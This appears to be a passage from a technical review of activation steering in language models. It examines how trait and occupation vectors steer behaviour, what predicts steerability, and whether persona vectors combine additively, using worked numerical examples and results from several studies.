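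### Natural, steerable and intractable traits

The comparison with prompting leaves out the model's score with neither a prompt nor a vector. If the model scored 88 for agreeableness by default and 91 with steering, the vector would have added only 3 points, but without the default score the result would look like a success.

Zeng and colleagues measured this starting point for 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. They took the traits from four domains: clinical conversation, general style and personality, elementary teaching, and agentic work, in which a model carries out tasks with some independence. For trait t, let Bₜ be the average score without steering and sₜ,ₗ(α) the average score when steering at layer l with strength α. The gain is the average improvement at the highest strength, 2.5, over the set L of layers tested:

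Δₜ = (1/|L|) Σₗ [sₜ,ₗ(2.5) − sₜ,ₗ(0)]

They then gave each trait one of three labels:

- Natural traits start at 70 or more and gain at most 10 points.
- Steerable traits start below 70 and gain at least 10, with scores rising with strength in at least one layer.
- Intractable traits start below 70 and gain at most 10, or the procedure cannot produce a usable vector for them.

The table shows how many traits received each label. One general trait is missing for gpt-oss-20b, because the procedure gave no usable vector.

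| Domain | Model | Steerable | Natural | Intractable | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical (17 traits) | Qwen3-8B | 10 | 6 | 1 | 18.4 |
| | gpt-oss-20b | 10 | 6 | 1 | 11.6 |
| General (19 traits) | Qwen3-8B | 16 | 3 | 0 | 21.4 |
| | gpt-oss-20b | 7 | 7 | 4 | 11.3 |
| Elementary teaching (8 traits) | Qwen3-8B | 2 | 6 | 0 | 8.1 |
| | gpt-oss-20b | 1 | 7 | 0 | 3.7 |
| Agentic (9 traits) | Qwen3-8B | 0 | 9 | 0 | 3.8 |
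| | gpt-oss-20b | 0 | 9 | 0 | 2.4 |

Exaggerated or undesirable traits gained the most. Hyperbole had the largest gain in both models, 42.3 points in Qwen and 45.5 in gpt-oss. In Qwen, impoliteness, rigid adherence to protocol, hallucination and over-identification with the patient came next. In the teaching domain, only expressive traits were steerable: creativity in both models and passion in Qwen. Patience, gentleness and the other caring traits were natural.

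The clinical traits are the closest these experiments come to a profession. A psychologist who had not seen the results judged seven of the 17 traits desirable in a clinician. Six of those seven, including empathy and epistemic humility, were natural in both models, and none of the ten undesirable traits was. A vector for a good therapist might therefore appear weaker than one for a bad therapist, because the default Assistant already behaves much like a good therapist.

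#### How a high starting score hides an effect

Scores can't exceed 100, so a trait that starts at Bₜ can gain at most 100 − Bₜ points. A trait that starts above 90 therefore can't reach the 10-point gain, however well its vector works. For example, if steering raises hyperbole from 20 to 60 and empathy from 92 to 96, both scores move half the distance to the maximum, but hyperbole gains 40 points and empathy gains only 4.

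The labels therefore reflect the model's default behaviour more than its vectors. Zeng and colleagues could predict most of them without steering. They classed a trait as natural if it scored 70 or more before steering, intractable if the model refused to produce examples of it, and steerable otherwise. These rules reproduced 92.5% of the labels in Qwen and 88.5% in gpt-oss. One way to test a natural trait's vector is to subtract it and see whether the trait weakens, but the study did not systematically test negative strengths.

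A ceiling doesn't explain the results for every natural trait, because steering sometimes lowered the score. In gpt-oss, steering towards humour lowered the humour score by 27.4 points, and steering towards emotional containment (staying calm when a patient is distressed) lowered the containment score by 15.4. Perhaps the highest steering strength disrupted behaviours that the model already performed well.

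Averaging over layers can also hide a vector that works at one layer but does harm at others. The boundaries between labels are somewhat arbitrary. The study counts optimism in gpt-oss as steerable, although it started at 76.0 and gained 10.3, which fits none of the three definitions. Changing the required gain to 5 or 15 points relabelled up to 10 traits per model, while moving the starting cut-off by 5 points relabelled none.

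A ceiling is an unlikely explanation for Llama's weak response to the occupational vectors, because role prompts did much better on the same questions.

### Personality directions that read better than they steer

*Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (Frising and Balcells, 2025) studied the Big Five personality traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and openness. The researchers had Llama 3.3 70B answer a 50-item personality questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters and explain its answers. They used the answers to score each character on the five traits, and the explanations as a description of the character. They then gave the model each description, asked it ten general questions and stored the activations.

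In place of a difference in means, they used linear regression to find a direction w for each trait and layer. They averaged the activations of all characters with the same score s, giving an average a(s), and fitted

s ≈ w · a(s) + b

The directions for different traits overlapped little. They also clearly separated adjectives, taken from outside the questionnaire, that describe high and low levels of each trait. This separation was most accurate in the middle to late layers.

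To test steering, the researchers gave the model ten statements, such as "I make friends easily" and "I don't talk a lot", and asked it to choose the five that suited it best. Steering along the extraversion direction changed which statements it chose. In open-ended writing, however, they report that steering had limited influence and that more context in the prompt could easily override it.

This does not show that the model does not use the information that can be read along these directions, because a direction that is good for reading a trait can be poor for steering it. Suppose the first number in an activation is extraversion plus answer length, and the second is answer length alone. Subtracting the second from the first gives extraversion, so the best reading direction is (1, −1). But raising extraversion while keeping answer length the same changes the activation by (1, 0). Adding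 (1, −1) would also lower the second number, which the model may use for something else.

Another possible reason is when the researchers added the vectors. Frising and Balcells added theirs only at the last token of the prompt, whereas Zeng and colleagues kept adding theirs while the model wrote. Adding a vector once may be enough to affect a choice the model makes immediately, but the effect may wear off over several paragraphs. Repeating the open-ended test with the vector added at every generated token would help show whether the direction was poor or the steering was too brief.

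### Does separation in activation space predict steering?

Studies disagree on whether the distance between activations with and without a trait predicts how well the vector between them steers. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) and *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) found that it does, while Bas and Novak found that it does not. The studies differ in almost everything they measured.

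| | Braun | Bhattarai and Alhanai | Bas and Novak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | 36 behaviours | 38 persona, truthfulness and safety datasets | 50 behaviours |
| Models | Llama 2 7B | six, with 3 to 14 billion parameters | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Layers | 13 | many | 15 |
| Separation | relative to spread | relative to spread | difference between averages |
| Steering outcome | shift in preference between two answers | shift in preference between two answers | judged score of written answers |
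| Correlation | significant | r = 0.76 | r = −0.045 |

Bas and Novak's correlation covers 50 behaviours, and its 95% confidence interval is about −0.32 to 0.24. They are therefore unlikely to have missed by chance a relationship as strong as the one Bhattarai and Alhanai report.

#### Distance and spread

Braun projected the activations onto the line through the two averages, then divided the distance between the averages by the typical spread along the line. He also measured how closely the difference within each pair of examples aligned with the overall vector. Higher values of both measures predicted larger steering effects and fewer prompts on which steering made the intended answer less likely. This happened on about a third of all prompts, and the share for individual behaviours ranged from 3% to 50%.

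Bhattarai and Alhanai used a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = ‖μ‖² / (Tr Σ⁺ + Tr Σ⁻)

Here μ is the difference between the mean activations with and without the trait, and Tr Σ⁺ and Tr Σ⁻ are the total variances of those two groups. Suppose that, for each of two traits, the group means are 4 units apart. If the variances are 2 and 2 for the first trait, the ratio is 16/4 = 4. If they are 32 and 32 for the second, the ratio is 16/64 = 0.25. The distance between means is the same for both traits, but the groups overlap far more for the second.

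This difference could account for much of the disagreement. Bhattarai and Alhanai tested the persona datasets in Llama 3.1 8B, the model Bas and Novak used, and found that steering had a correlation of −0.03 with squared distance alone and 0.70 with the signal-to-noise ratio. The match with Bas and Novak's −0.045 is suggestive but may be partly a coincidence. When Bhattarai and Alhanai compared ranks instead of raw values, distance alone did predict steering (ρ = 0.49), and in the Qwen and Gemma models it had correlations of 0.60 to 0.72. Bas and Novak's rank correlation was still slightly negative (ρ = −0.12).

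It is also unclear what Bas and Novak mean by separation. They describe it in one passage as a distance between activations, and in another as the difference between the trait scores of the examples used to build the vector. If they used scores, their result does not concern activation space.

#### What counts as successful steering

The studies also measured different outcomes. Braun, as well as Bhattarai and Alhanai, measured how much steering shifted the model's preference between two fixed answers, such as "Yes" and "No". Bas and Novak used the final score, which includes the model's starting point. A trait the model already shows strongly can therefore score 90 even if its vector is ineffective, while a trait that steering raises from 10 to 60 gets a lower score. This would weaken the correlation between separation and the final score even if separation accurately predicted how much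 steering changed each trait.

The measure of change has a bias in the other direction. In both studies that found a relationship, the experimenter adds a multiple λ of the unscaled vector μ. For small pushes, the preference shifts by about

λ μ · g = λ ‖μ‖ ‖g‖ cos θ

where g is the direction in which the preference rises fastest and θ is the angle between μ and g. A longer vector moves the activation further at the same λ, so it tends to have a larger effect. Length also raises the signal-to-noise ratio, so part of the correlation may be mechanical. Rescaling every vector to the same length before steering would show how much of it remains.

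#### The range of cases compared

Separation may also predict how well different behaviours can be steered even if increasing it doesn't improve steering. Braun built vectors from seven types of prompt. Adding instructions or worked examples made the individual activation differences agree more closely, but no type of prompt clearly steered better than the rest. Vectors built for the same behaviour from different types of prompt could be nearly perpendicular, with cosines as low as 0.07, but the prompt types tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours.

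Bas and Novak used instructions for every target. If these separated nearly every behaviour clearly, the remaining differences in separation might not predict much about which behaviours steer well. The two studies that found a relationship mainly built their vectors by attaching opposite answers to the same question, a method that separates some behaviours much better than others.

Zeng and colleagues fitted a regression on instruction-based vectors themselves, which achieved rank correlations of about 0.6 for 32 traits not used in the fitting. The geometry of such vectors can evidently carry some information about steering, even if simple distance does not.

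Probe accuracy is a poor substitute for these measures. Braun also trained linear classifiers on 500 activations with each behaviour and 500 without it. The classifiers could separate the two groups almost completely, even for behaviours that were hard to steer. With 4,096 numbers per activation, a linear classifier can usually separate 1,000 points even if their labels are random, which is the problem Hewitt and Liang expose with their control tasks.

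#### Why might separation matter?

Bhattarai and Alhanai suggest that good separation indicates that the estimated vector matches the model's true direction for the behaviour. They tested this on artificial activations, where they knew the true direction, and the signal-to-noise ratio correlated strongly with the estimated vector's alignment with it (ρ = 0.91).

Simple statistics predicts this result. If the noise is independent between examples and spread over many dimensions, an estimate from n examples on each side has a cosine with the true direction of about

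1 / √(1 + 1/(n × SNR))

With a ratio of 0.01, 10 examples give a cosine of 0.30 and 100 give 0.71. Every run of the simulation used 400 pairs, so the alignment depended mostly on the ratio. The formula also helps explain why Bas and Novak could steer more strongly with vectors built from 100 or more examples than from 10.

However, sampling noise is unlikely to explain the differences between behaviours in real models. Braun found that most vectors built from 150 examples had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with a vector built from 500. He used 250 examples, and the behaviours still varied greatly in how well they steered. A stable vector can still be wrong if the examples differ consistently in some unintended way or, as Braun thinks more likely, if no single direction represents the behaviour.

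These results don't show that separation reliably predicts whether a model can be steered into an occupation, because the positive ones come from choices between fixed answers, not free text.

### Why a small change in strength can have a large effect

In the forced-choice test of extraversion, the model's choices changed in sudden steps as steering strength increased. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation that covers both steering and prompting. The paper treats the model as if it held a degree of belief that it should answer as a given persona. Examples in the prompt act as evidence for the persona, and steering changes the initial belief.

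They tested this mainly in Llama 3.1 8B with five personas: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. The model read up to 128 questions with answers that fitted the persona, then said "Yes" or "No" to a new statement. If p is the probability of the answer that fits the persona, their model, in slightly simplified notation, is

log[p / (1 − p)] = b + a·m + c·Nᵏ

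The left side is the log-odds of that answer. On the right, b is the model's initial tendency, m is the steering strength and N is the number of examples. The exponent k is below 1, so each further example adds less than the one before. The researchers fitted a, b, c and k to the data.

Steering adds a constant amount to the log-odds for each unit of strength, but the probability follows an S-shaped curve. With b = −4, a = 2 and no examples, it changes as follows:

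| Strength m | Log-odds | Probability of the persona's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 1.8% |
| 1 | −2 | 11.9% |
| 2 | 0 | 50.0% |
| 3 | 2 | 88.1% |
| 4 | 4 | 98.2% |

The same increase in strength adds 10 points at the start, 38 in the middle and 10 at the end. If the model always gives its more likely answer, the change is even more abrupt, because the answer switches when the log-odds pass zero. Each statement in a list has its own starting value b, so it switches at a different strength, −b/a. This would produce unequally spaced steps like those Frising and Balcells observed.

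The formula also predicts how many examples the persona needs in order to take over. Setting the log-odds to zero gives

N* = [−(b + a·m)/c]^(1/k)

With c = 1 and k = 0.5, the model in the table needs 16 examples to reach its turning point without steering, 4 at a strength of 1, and none at a strength of 2. Across the five personas, Bigelow and colleagues predicted the turning points with a correlation of 0.97. For steering strengths left out of the fitting, their predicted probabilities had an average correlation of 0.98 with the measured values.

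The S-shaped curve gives another way to understand natural traits. If a model already gives a persona's answer 98% of the time, steering can raise that rate only slightly, even if it raises the log-odds as much as it would elsewhere. The curve also suggests why context can override steering, since evidence against a persona lowers the same log-odds that steering raises. These comparisons with the studies of written answers are only approximate, however, because trait scores from a judge aren't probabilities.

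The personas in these experiments are simpler than occupations. Each is a tendency to agree with certain statements, and the model only has to choose between "Yes" and "No". Adding the effects of a prompt and a vector for one persona is also different from combining two personas.

The formula holds only within a limited range of steering strengths. In Llama, this was −3 to 3 for psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism, and −1.5 to 1.5 for the other two personas. Steering had no clear effect on phi-4-mini-instruct. The formula predicts that stronger steering should never weaken a persona, but Bas and Novak found that it often did, as the answers lost coherence. A role that the model is very unlikely to adopt by default might therefore require steering so strong that the model stops writing sensible text. If so, no strength would work at that layer, even with a vector that points in the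 right direction.

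## What would make personas compositional

To predict anything about a warm judge from a vector for judges and a vector for warmth, we need a rule for combining them. The usual rule is addition. The standard statistical notation for it includes a separate term for whatever addition misses.

### The additive model

Suppose a model plays every combination of several occupations and several traits, and let v(i, j) be its average activation as occupation i with trait j. Then

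v(i, j) = m + aᵢ + bⱼ + cᵢⱼ

Here m is the average over all combinations, aᵢ is the average shift for occupation i across the traits, and bⱼ is the average shift for trait j across the occupations. The interaction cᵢⱼ is what remains for that pair. With cᵢⱼ included, the equation fits any activations. Personas are additive only if the interactions are zero or, in practice, no larger than sampling noise.

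Take four invented personas whose activations have two numbers each.

| | Severe | Warm | Effect of warmth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | (1, 0) | (1, 2) | (0, 2) |
| Judge | (4, 0) | (4, 1) | (0, 1) |

Warmth moves the nurse by 2 and the judge by only 1. Subtracting one effect from the other gives the interaction contrast:

(0, 1) − (0, 2) = (0, −1)

The terms m, aᵢ and bⱼ cancel in this subtraction, so the result would be (0, 0) if the personas were additive. An experimenter who used addition to predict the warm judge from the other three personas would get (4, 2), where the second number is twice its actual value.

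The best additive fit spreads the error over all four personas. Its values are m = (2.5, 0.75), a judge shift of (1.5, −0.25) and a warmth shift of (0, 0.75). This puts the warm judge at (4, 1.25) and leaves an interaction of (0, −0.25). The interactions are only 2% of the variance among the four personas because the two occupations are so far apart on the first number. So a fit can explain 98% of the variance and still overstate the effect of warmth on a judge by half.

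Steering experiments usually measure shifts from the default character. To include it, add a row for "no occupation" and a column for "no trait", which meet at the default activation d. Additivity then implies

v(judge, warm) − d = [v(judge, none) − d] + [v(none, warm) − d]

This is the prediction that an experimenter relies on when adding a role vector and a trait vector.

### Ideal words

*Linear Spaces of Meanings* (Trager, Perera and colleagues, 2023) applied the same decomposition to CLIP, a model that converts images and captions into vectors so they can be matched. The paper calls the shifts "ideal words". The ideal word for "green" is the average shift over green cars, green houses and every other green object in the set.

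They prove that such averages give the closest additive fit to any set of vectors. The fit is exact if and only if the difference between two combinations never depends on the parts they share, a condition the nurse and the judge violate. Additive vectors also span few dimensions. Twenty occupations and ten traits make 200 combinations, but their vectors would span at most 1 + 19 + 9 = 29 dimensions if they were additive.

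The words in "green house" interact, because "house" changes the meaning of "green". Trager and colleagues replaced this caption's vector with a sum of ideal words computed from five colours and four objects. In the sum, "green" meant the colour, as it does with most objects, and an image generator given the sum produced green-coloured houses.

They also used sums to label photographs with an attribute and an object. The table gives the percentage of photographs with both labels correct.

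| Vectors used | MIT-States (objects in various states) | UT Zappos (shoes) |
|---|---|---|
| One vector per full caption | 7.7 | 12.4 |
| Sum of captions naming only the attribute or the object | 10.0 | 8.4 |
| Sum of ideal words | 11.5 | 10.8 |

Ideal words outperformed separately captioned parts on both datasets. On MIT-States they also outperformed the full captions, using 360 vectors instead of 28,175. If personas behave similarly, the best vector for warmth might be an average over warm nurses, warm judges and other warm characters, and a vector taken from a warm default Assistant might combine less well. However, these results come from CLIP captions, so they are not direct evidence about personas.

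Additivity can also be stated in terms of probability. Trager and colleagues show that if the image vectors span the whole space, caption vectors are additive exactly when attribute and object are independent given any image. A photograph of a greenhouse breaks this condition, because it makes "green" likely together with "house" but not with "car". Personas could break a similar condition, because a few words of comfort may be routine from a nurse but strong evidence of warmth in a judge.

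### Adding activations, adding scores and playing both parts

"Two personas combine" can mean that their activations are additive, that their behaviour scores are additive, or that the model shows both personas in the same answer. The first doesn't guarantee the second, and the second doesn't guarantee the third.

Suppose the default character is at (0, 0), a judge at (1, 0), a warm character at (0, 1) and a warm judge at (1, 1). These activations are exactly additive. Suppose also that the later layers turn a position (x, y) into a warmth score of 80y − 50xy. The warm character scores 80 and the judge scores 0. Adding the gains predicts 80 for the warm judge, but the warm judge scores 30.

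Scores can be additive even when the model never combines the two qualities in one answer. Suppose the judge vector alone makes 50 of 100 answers sound like a judge's, and the warmth vector alone makes 50 of 100 answers warm. With both vectors, 50 answers sound like a cold judge's and the other 50 are warm but not judicial. Both averages match the additive prediction, yet no answer sounds like a warm judge's. To detect this, an experimenter has to score both qualities in each answer and count the answers that have both.

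The model can also play both parts when the scores do not add up. If a nurse vector and a warmth vector each raise warmth from 0 to 60, addition predicts 120 for the two together, but the scale stops at 100. The combination would therefore fail a test of additivity even if the model played a warm nurse perfectly.

Adding two vectors at one layer makes the activations at that layer additive by construction. Steering with the sum therefore tests what the later layers do with it, but doesn't show where the model's activations would be if a prompt asked for the same combination. In the nurse and judge example, the sum is at (4, 2) and the activations for a prompted warm judge are at (4, 1), though both might produce convincing warm judges.

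### Perpendicular vectors

Whether personas combine additively does not depend on whether their vectors are perpendicular. For example, if the severe nurse is at (1, 0), the warm nurse at (2, 2), the severe judge at (4, 0) and the warm judge at (5, 2), then warmth moves both occupations by (1, 2). The personas are exactly additive, although the warmth shift has a cosine of 0.45 with the shift from nurse to judge, (3, 0).

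Perpendicular steps do not ensure additivity either. In the original example, the step from the severe nurse to the severe judge is (3, 0), and the step from the severe nurse to the warm nurse is (0, 2). These steps are perpendicular, but adding both to the severe nurse does not give the warm judge.

Perpendicular vectors can still affect the same behaviour. A small push v changes a warmth score by about g · v, where g is the score's gradient, the direction in which it rises fastest. If g is (−0.5, 1), the warmth vector (0, 2) raises the score by about 2, but the perpendicular judge vector (3, 0) lowers it by about 1.5. Larger pushes can interfere in further ways because the later layers are not linear.

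### From two poles to many professions

The idea that concepts correspond to directions is known as the linear representation hypothesis. A substantial fraction of earlier work, according to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), mainly assumes it in order to justify tools such as probes and steering vectors. Park, Choe and Veitch (2024), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, made it precise for concepts that contrast two values, such as male and female. They start from the model's last step, which gives each possible next token y a probability proportional to

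exp(λ(x) · γ(y))

where λ(x) is the final activation after the text x, and γ(y) is the vector for token y in the output matrix. A direction represents "female" if adding it to λ(x) makes female words more likely and leaves the probabilities of causally separable concepts unchanged. Two concepts are causally separable if every combination of their values makes sense. Gender and language qualify, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" all exist.

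Warmth and occupation seem separable in this sense, because we can imagine both warm and severe nurses, and both warm and severe judges. But a model may still link them. Gender and occupation are logically separable too, yet An and colleagues found that a person's stated job shifted the gender that models inferred. The definition describes what an ideal direction would do, but does not show that a persona has one.

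#### Choosing how to measure angles

Park, Choe and Veitch also argue that the ordinary angle between vectors is the wrong one. Their causal inner product makes causally separable concepts perpendicular. In the version used by *When Language Representations Interact* (2026), it corrects for the way the numbers in the output vectors vary together:

⟨u, w⟩ = uᵀ Σ⁻¹ w

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the output vectors. Suppose the two numbers have variances of 1 and 2 and a covariance of 1. The warmth shift (1, 2) and the judge shift (3, 0), which had a cosine of 0.45 by the ordinary measure, then have an inner product of exactly zero.

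The four personas built from these shifts are additive under both measures. An invertible linear change of coordinates preserves sums but can create or destroy right angles, so a report that two persona vectors are perpendicular needs to specify the measure. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) makes a similar but broader point, treating the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations count as the same. Perpendicular concept vectors still matter in the theory of steering. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) describes them as the ideal case, in which steering one concept does not disturb another.

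#### Professions as corners

A profession such as nurse has no natural opposite, unlike male or female. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) extends the theory to such categories. It gives each category its own vector, with a length as well as a direction, based on the contrast between belonging to the category and not belonging. Under suitable conditions, the vectors for k alternatives are the corners of a simplex, a shape with k − 1 dimensions, such as a triangle for three alternatives or a tetrahedron for four. The corners have no order, and no single axis runs through them all.

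If occupations follow this pattern, nurse, judge, cook and plumber would together need three dimensions. The additive model allows for this because every occupation has its own shift aᵢ. The theory is also a reason for caution in building a two-sided contrast for an occupation, as Sampedro Mazon and colleagues propose to try on Llama. A vector from cashier to lawyer points away from cashiers as well as towards lawyers, and choosing a different opposite would give a different vector.

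The variance in the map of 275 roles is concentrated in a few dimensions, so the map does not look like a regular simplex, which would spread the variance evenly over 274. The roles could still form a very flattened simplex, with the small distinctions between similar jobs in the remaining dimensions.

The theory also covers categories within categories. Park and colleagues derive that the vector for "animal" should be perpendicular to the step from "animal" to "mammal" and to steps between kinds of mammal. For occupations, this would mean that moving from nurse to surgeon leaves the "health worker" component unchanged. The vector for "nurse" would then be the sum of "health worker" and a step towards nursing. This form of composition combines a profession's general and specific parts, but it predicts nothing about adding a trait such as warmth.

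Park and colleagues tested the theory on Gemma with 957 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. Their results might be weaker evidence about language than they appear. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that the right angles and the polytopes (the wider class of shapes that includes simplices) are "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces". Random vectors with thousands of numbers are nearly perpendicular, and a handful of random points almost always form a simplex. Randomness does not explain why some categories are closer than others. Choe, Veitch and colleagues (2025) show in slides on the final version of the work that the cosines between category vectors reflect the categories' distances in WordNet, with shuffled vectors for comparison. These hierarchies may arise simply from how often words appear near one another. *Hierarchical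 Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) derives them from those frequencies, without exactly perpendicular directions.

Personas also differ from these categories. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out that Park and colleagues' method covers only the output matrix and concepts that fit in a single token. "M&A lawyer" takes more than one token, and researchers extract role vectors from middle layers over whole answers. Traits are difficult as well. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) notes that even truthfulness does not correspond to particular pairs of tokens.

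### A theorem about adding two traits

Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026), in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, state a theorem that applies directly to trait vectors. Their main aim is to measure the Big Five traits in a way that depends less on the wording of questions, but their Theorem 4.1 concerns what happens when an experimenter adds two trait vectors to an activation h:

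h(λ) = h + vᵢ + λvⱼ

The prediction depends on α, the cosine similarity between the two vectors. If α is zero or positive, both traits score close to the maximum whenever λ is at least 1 − α plus a small allowance for error. If α is negative, no value of λ brings both scores close to the maximum.

The theorem needs three conditions:

- For small changes, the quantity behind a trait's score responds only to movement along that trait's own vector, apart from a small error. More of it never lowers the score.
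- Adapting the model to a trait mostly amplifies the part of each activation that already lies along the trait's direction.
- Each vector, added alone, already produces a nearly perfect score for its trait.

A simplified case shows where the threshold comes from. Suppose both vectors have length 1 and each trait appears only if the activation moves by at least 1 along that trait's direction. Adding the sum moves the activation by 1 + λα along the first direction and by α + λ along the second, so the second trait requires λ ≥ 1 − α.

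| Cosine α | λ | Movement along first trait | Movement along second trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −0.5 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Adding one trait's vector also strengthens the other trait if the cosine between their vectors is positive, and weakens it if the cosine is negative. At a cosine of −1, the vectors point in opposite directions, as with warmth and severity on a single scale, and they cancel.

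For partly opposed traits, however, the impossibility depends on fixing the first vector's strength at 1. At a cosine of −0.5, doubling both vectors moves the activation by 2 − 1 = 1 along each trait, which is enough. But it also moves the activation twice as far overall as either original vector alone would, perhaps beyond the range in which the approximation holds. In this simplified case, only exactly opposite traits leave no pair of strengths that works. Slightly opposed traits hardly conflict, since at a cosine of −0.01 and a λ of 1 the activation moves by 0.99 along each.

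The conditions are also hard to meet. The third clearly fails for the occupational vectors that Sampedro Mazon and colleagues tested, since most of the resulting answers were not fully in role. The first does not allow the interference between perpendicular vectors described above, and it fails once steering is strong enough to weaken the persona. Ma and colleagues print no proof of the theorem, and their experiments measure traits one at a time. The theorem is best read as describing when addition would work if traits behaved linearly. Experiments that add vectors together can test whether they do.

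Under another theorem in the paper, a weighted sum of the Big Five vectors can produce a new persona, such as an occupation, if the persona's direction lies almost entirely within the space those vectors span. This version of the theorem assumes that the five directions are perpendicular, although Ma and colleagues acknowledge that trait directions can be correlated. Even if they were perpendicular, the theorem would cover a nurse persona only if very little of the nurse direction concerned things like medical knowledge, which personality traits do not supply.

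### Different vectors with the same effect

Suppose a sum of vectors does produce convincing warm judges. It would still be unclear whether the model itself represents a warm judge that way. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that behaviour alone cannot single out a vector. For small changes, the model's output scores o, which determine the next token's probabilities, respond approximately linearly:

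o(h + αv) ≈ o(h) + αJv

Here α is the steering strength, and J is a table showing how much each output score changes with each number in the activation. If some vector v₀ has no effect on the output, so that Jv₀ = 0, then

J(v + v₀) = Jv

and v + v₀ steers exactly as v does. Any multiple of v₀ would do as well, so there are infinitely many such vectors. If, for example, the output depended only on the second of two numbers, (0, 2) and (5, 2) would have identical effects, despite a cosine of only 0.37.

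The argument is valid if such a v₀ exists, but J changes from prompt to prompt, so v₀ would need to have no effect on any prompt's output. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated the number of ineffective directions from how activations vary across 200 prompts, but acknowledge they did not verify that these directions leave the output unchanged.

They tested the idea with five traits, including politeness and truthfulness, in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Adding a random perpendicular vector of length 1 to a trait vector changed the trait's score by an average of 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. They count anything below 0.2 as negligible. If the trait vectors were much longer than 1, the test was easy to pass.

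When Venkatesh and Kurapath instead added perpendicular vectors as long as the trait vector, the output scores changed. In Qwen, they changed about as much as when the trait vector itself was added (for politeness, 52.95 against 53.14). Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise that replacing the trait vector with a random one changed the scores more. But replacing a vector with a perpendicular one of equal length moves the activation √2 times as far as adding the perpendicular vector does. If only distance mattered, adding would therefore change the scores about 0.71 times as much as replacing. Qwen's ratios were between 0.67 and 0.73. Llama's were lower, at 0.47 to 0.68, which is better evidence that perpendicular directions matter less. The experiments therefore support the claim that trait scores are similar, but not that outputs are identical.

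They also compared difference-in-means vectors with vectors found by principal component analysis. In Llama, the two sentiment vectors had a cosine of −0.54 but produced similar sentiment scores (0.19 standard deviations apart). Ineffective directions cannot explain this result, because if everything perpendicular to the first vector had no effect, the second would have pushed sentiment the opposite way. Either the perpendicular part had a substantial effect of its own or neither vector changed sentiment much.

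The general conclusion has other support. Braun found that nearly perpendicular vectors, built from different types of prompt, tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours. The conclusion is also compatible with facts about linear structure that do not depend on which vector is chosen. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes a theorem that, under certain conditions, models with identical output probabilities either all have a particular linear property or all lack it.

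The ambiguity also applies to sums of persona vectors. Adding a judge vector and a warmth vector may make the model act like a warm judge because the sum differs from the model's own representation of one only in directions that hardly affect the answer, or because it produces similar behaviour through a different mechanism. To find out whether the model's own personas are additive, researchers have to record its activations while it plays a warm judge without steering, and compare them with the sum.

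## Adding persona vectors together

Researchers have mostly tested how a model behaves after adding separately extracted vectors for personality traits, writing styles or languages, and rarely for professions. The results range from sums that have almost exactly the predicted effect to sums that weaken both traits.

### A sum that matched its prediction

The closest match is *PERSONA*, which extracts ten vectors from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one for each end of the Big Five scales. The "inventive" vector represents high openness, and the "nervous" vector represents high neuroticism. The researchers added these two vectors at strength 1.0 each, and GPT-4.1-mini scored the answers from 0 to 100 for each trait. It also scored carelessness, which neither vector targets, because the "nervous" vector overlaps with the "careless" one (cosine 0.60).

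If scores add up, then

score(both) = score(Inventive) + score(Nervous) − score(neither)

| Vector added | Inventive | Nervous | Careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3 | 13.0 | 2.8 |
| Inventive | 88.4 | 12.8 | 3.5 |
| Nervous | 63.1 | 45.6 | 10.5 |
| Both, predicted | 88.2 | 45.4 | 11.2 |
| Both, observed | 87.9 | 44.8 | 11.2 |

Every observed score is within 0.6 points of its prediction, so the interaction between these two traits is close to zero. However, *PERSONA* reports such a prediction only for this pair, whose vectors overlap little. Other vectors in the set overlap a lot, although the paper describes them as approximately orthogonal. The cosine is 0.75 between Calm and Dependable and 0.64 between Outgoing and Careless.

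Scores can fail to add up even when both vectors are the same. Adding the Nervous vector to itself is equivalent to steering with it at strength 2.0. The formula then predicts a nervousness score of 78.2, but the observed score was 96.8. For the Careless vector, the formula predicts 164.8, which is above the scale's maximum of 100. The good match at strength 1.0 may therefore not hold at other strengths.

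*PERSONA* also reports an experiment that held the Outgoing vector at 1.0 while varying the strength of the Compassionate vector. The extraversion score moved by at most 1.2 points at any of five layers, which the paper treats as evidence that the traits are independent. The agreeableness scores are weaker evidence of independence when compared with the scores for the Compassionate vector alone.

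| Strength of Compassionate | Without Outgoing | With Outgoing |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 71.8 | 85.3 |
| 0 | 90.8 | 91.0 |
| 1 | 95.9 | 96.2 |
| 2 | 97.1 | 98.4 |

Subtracting the Compassionate vector lowered the score by 19.0 points without the Outgoing vector, but by only 5.7 points with it. If the two effects simply added, the combination would score 72.0, which is 13.3 points below the observed score. Perhaps an outgoing answer still sounds friendly when the model is less compassionate. The two columns come from separate experiments, so a difference in scoring may also explain part of this gap, though the other rows agree closely. At positive strengths, the scores in both columns are too close to 100 to reveal an interaction of this size.

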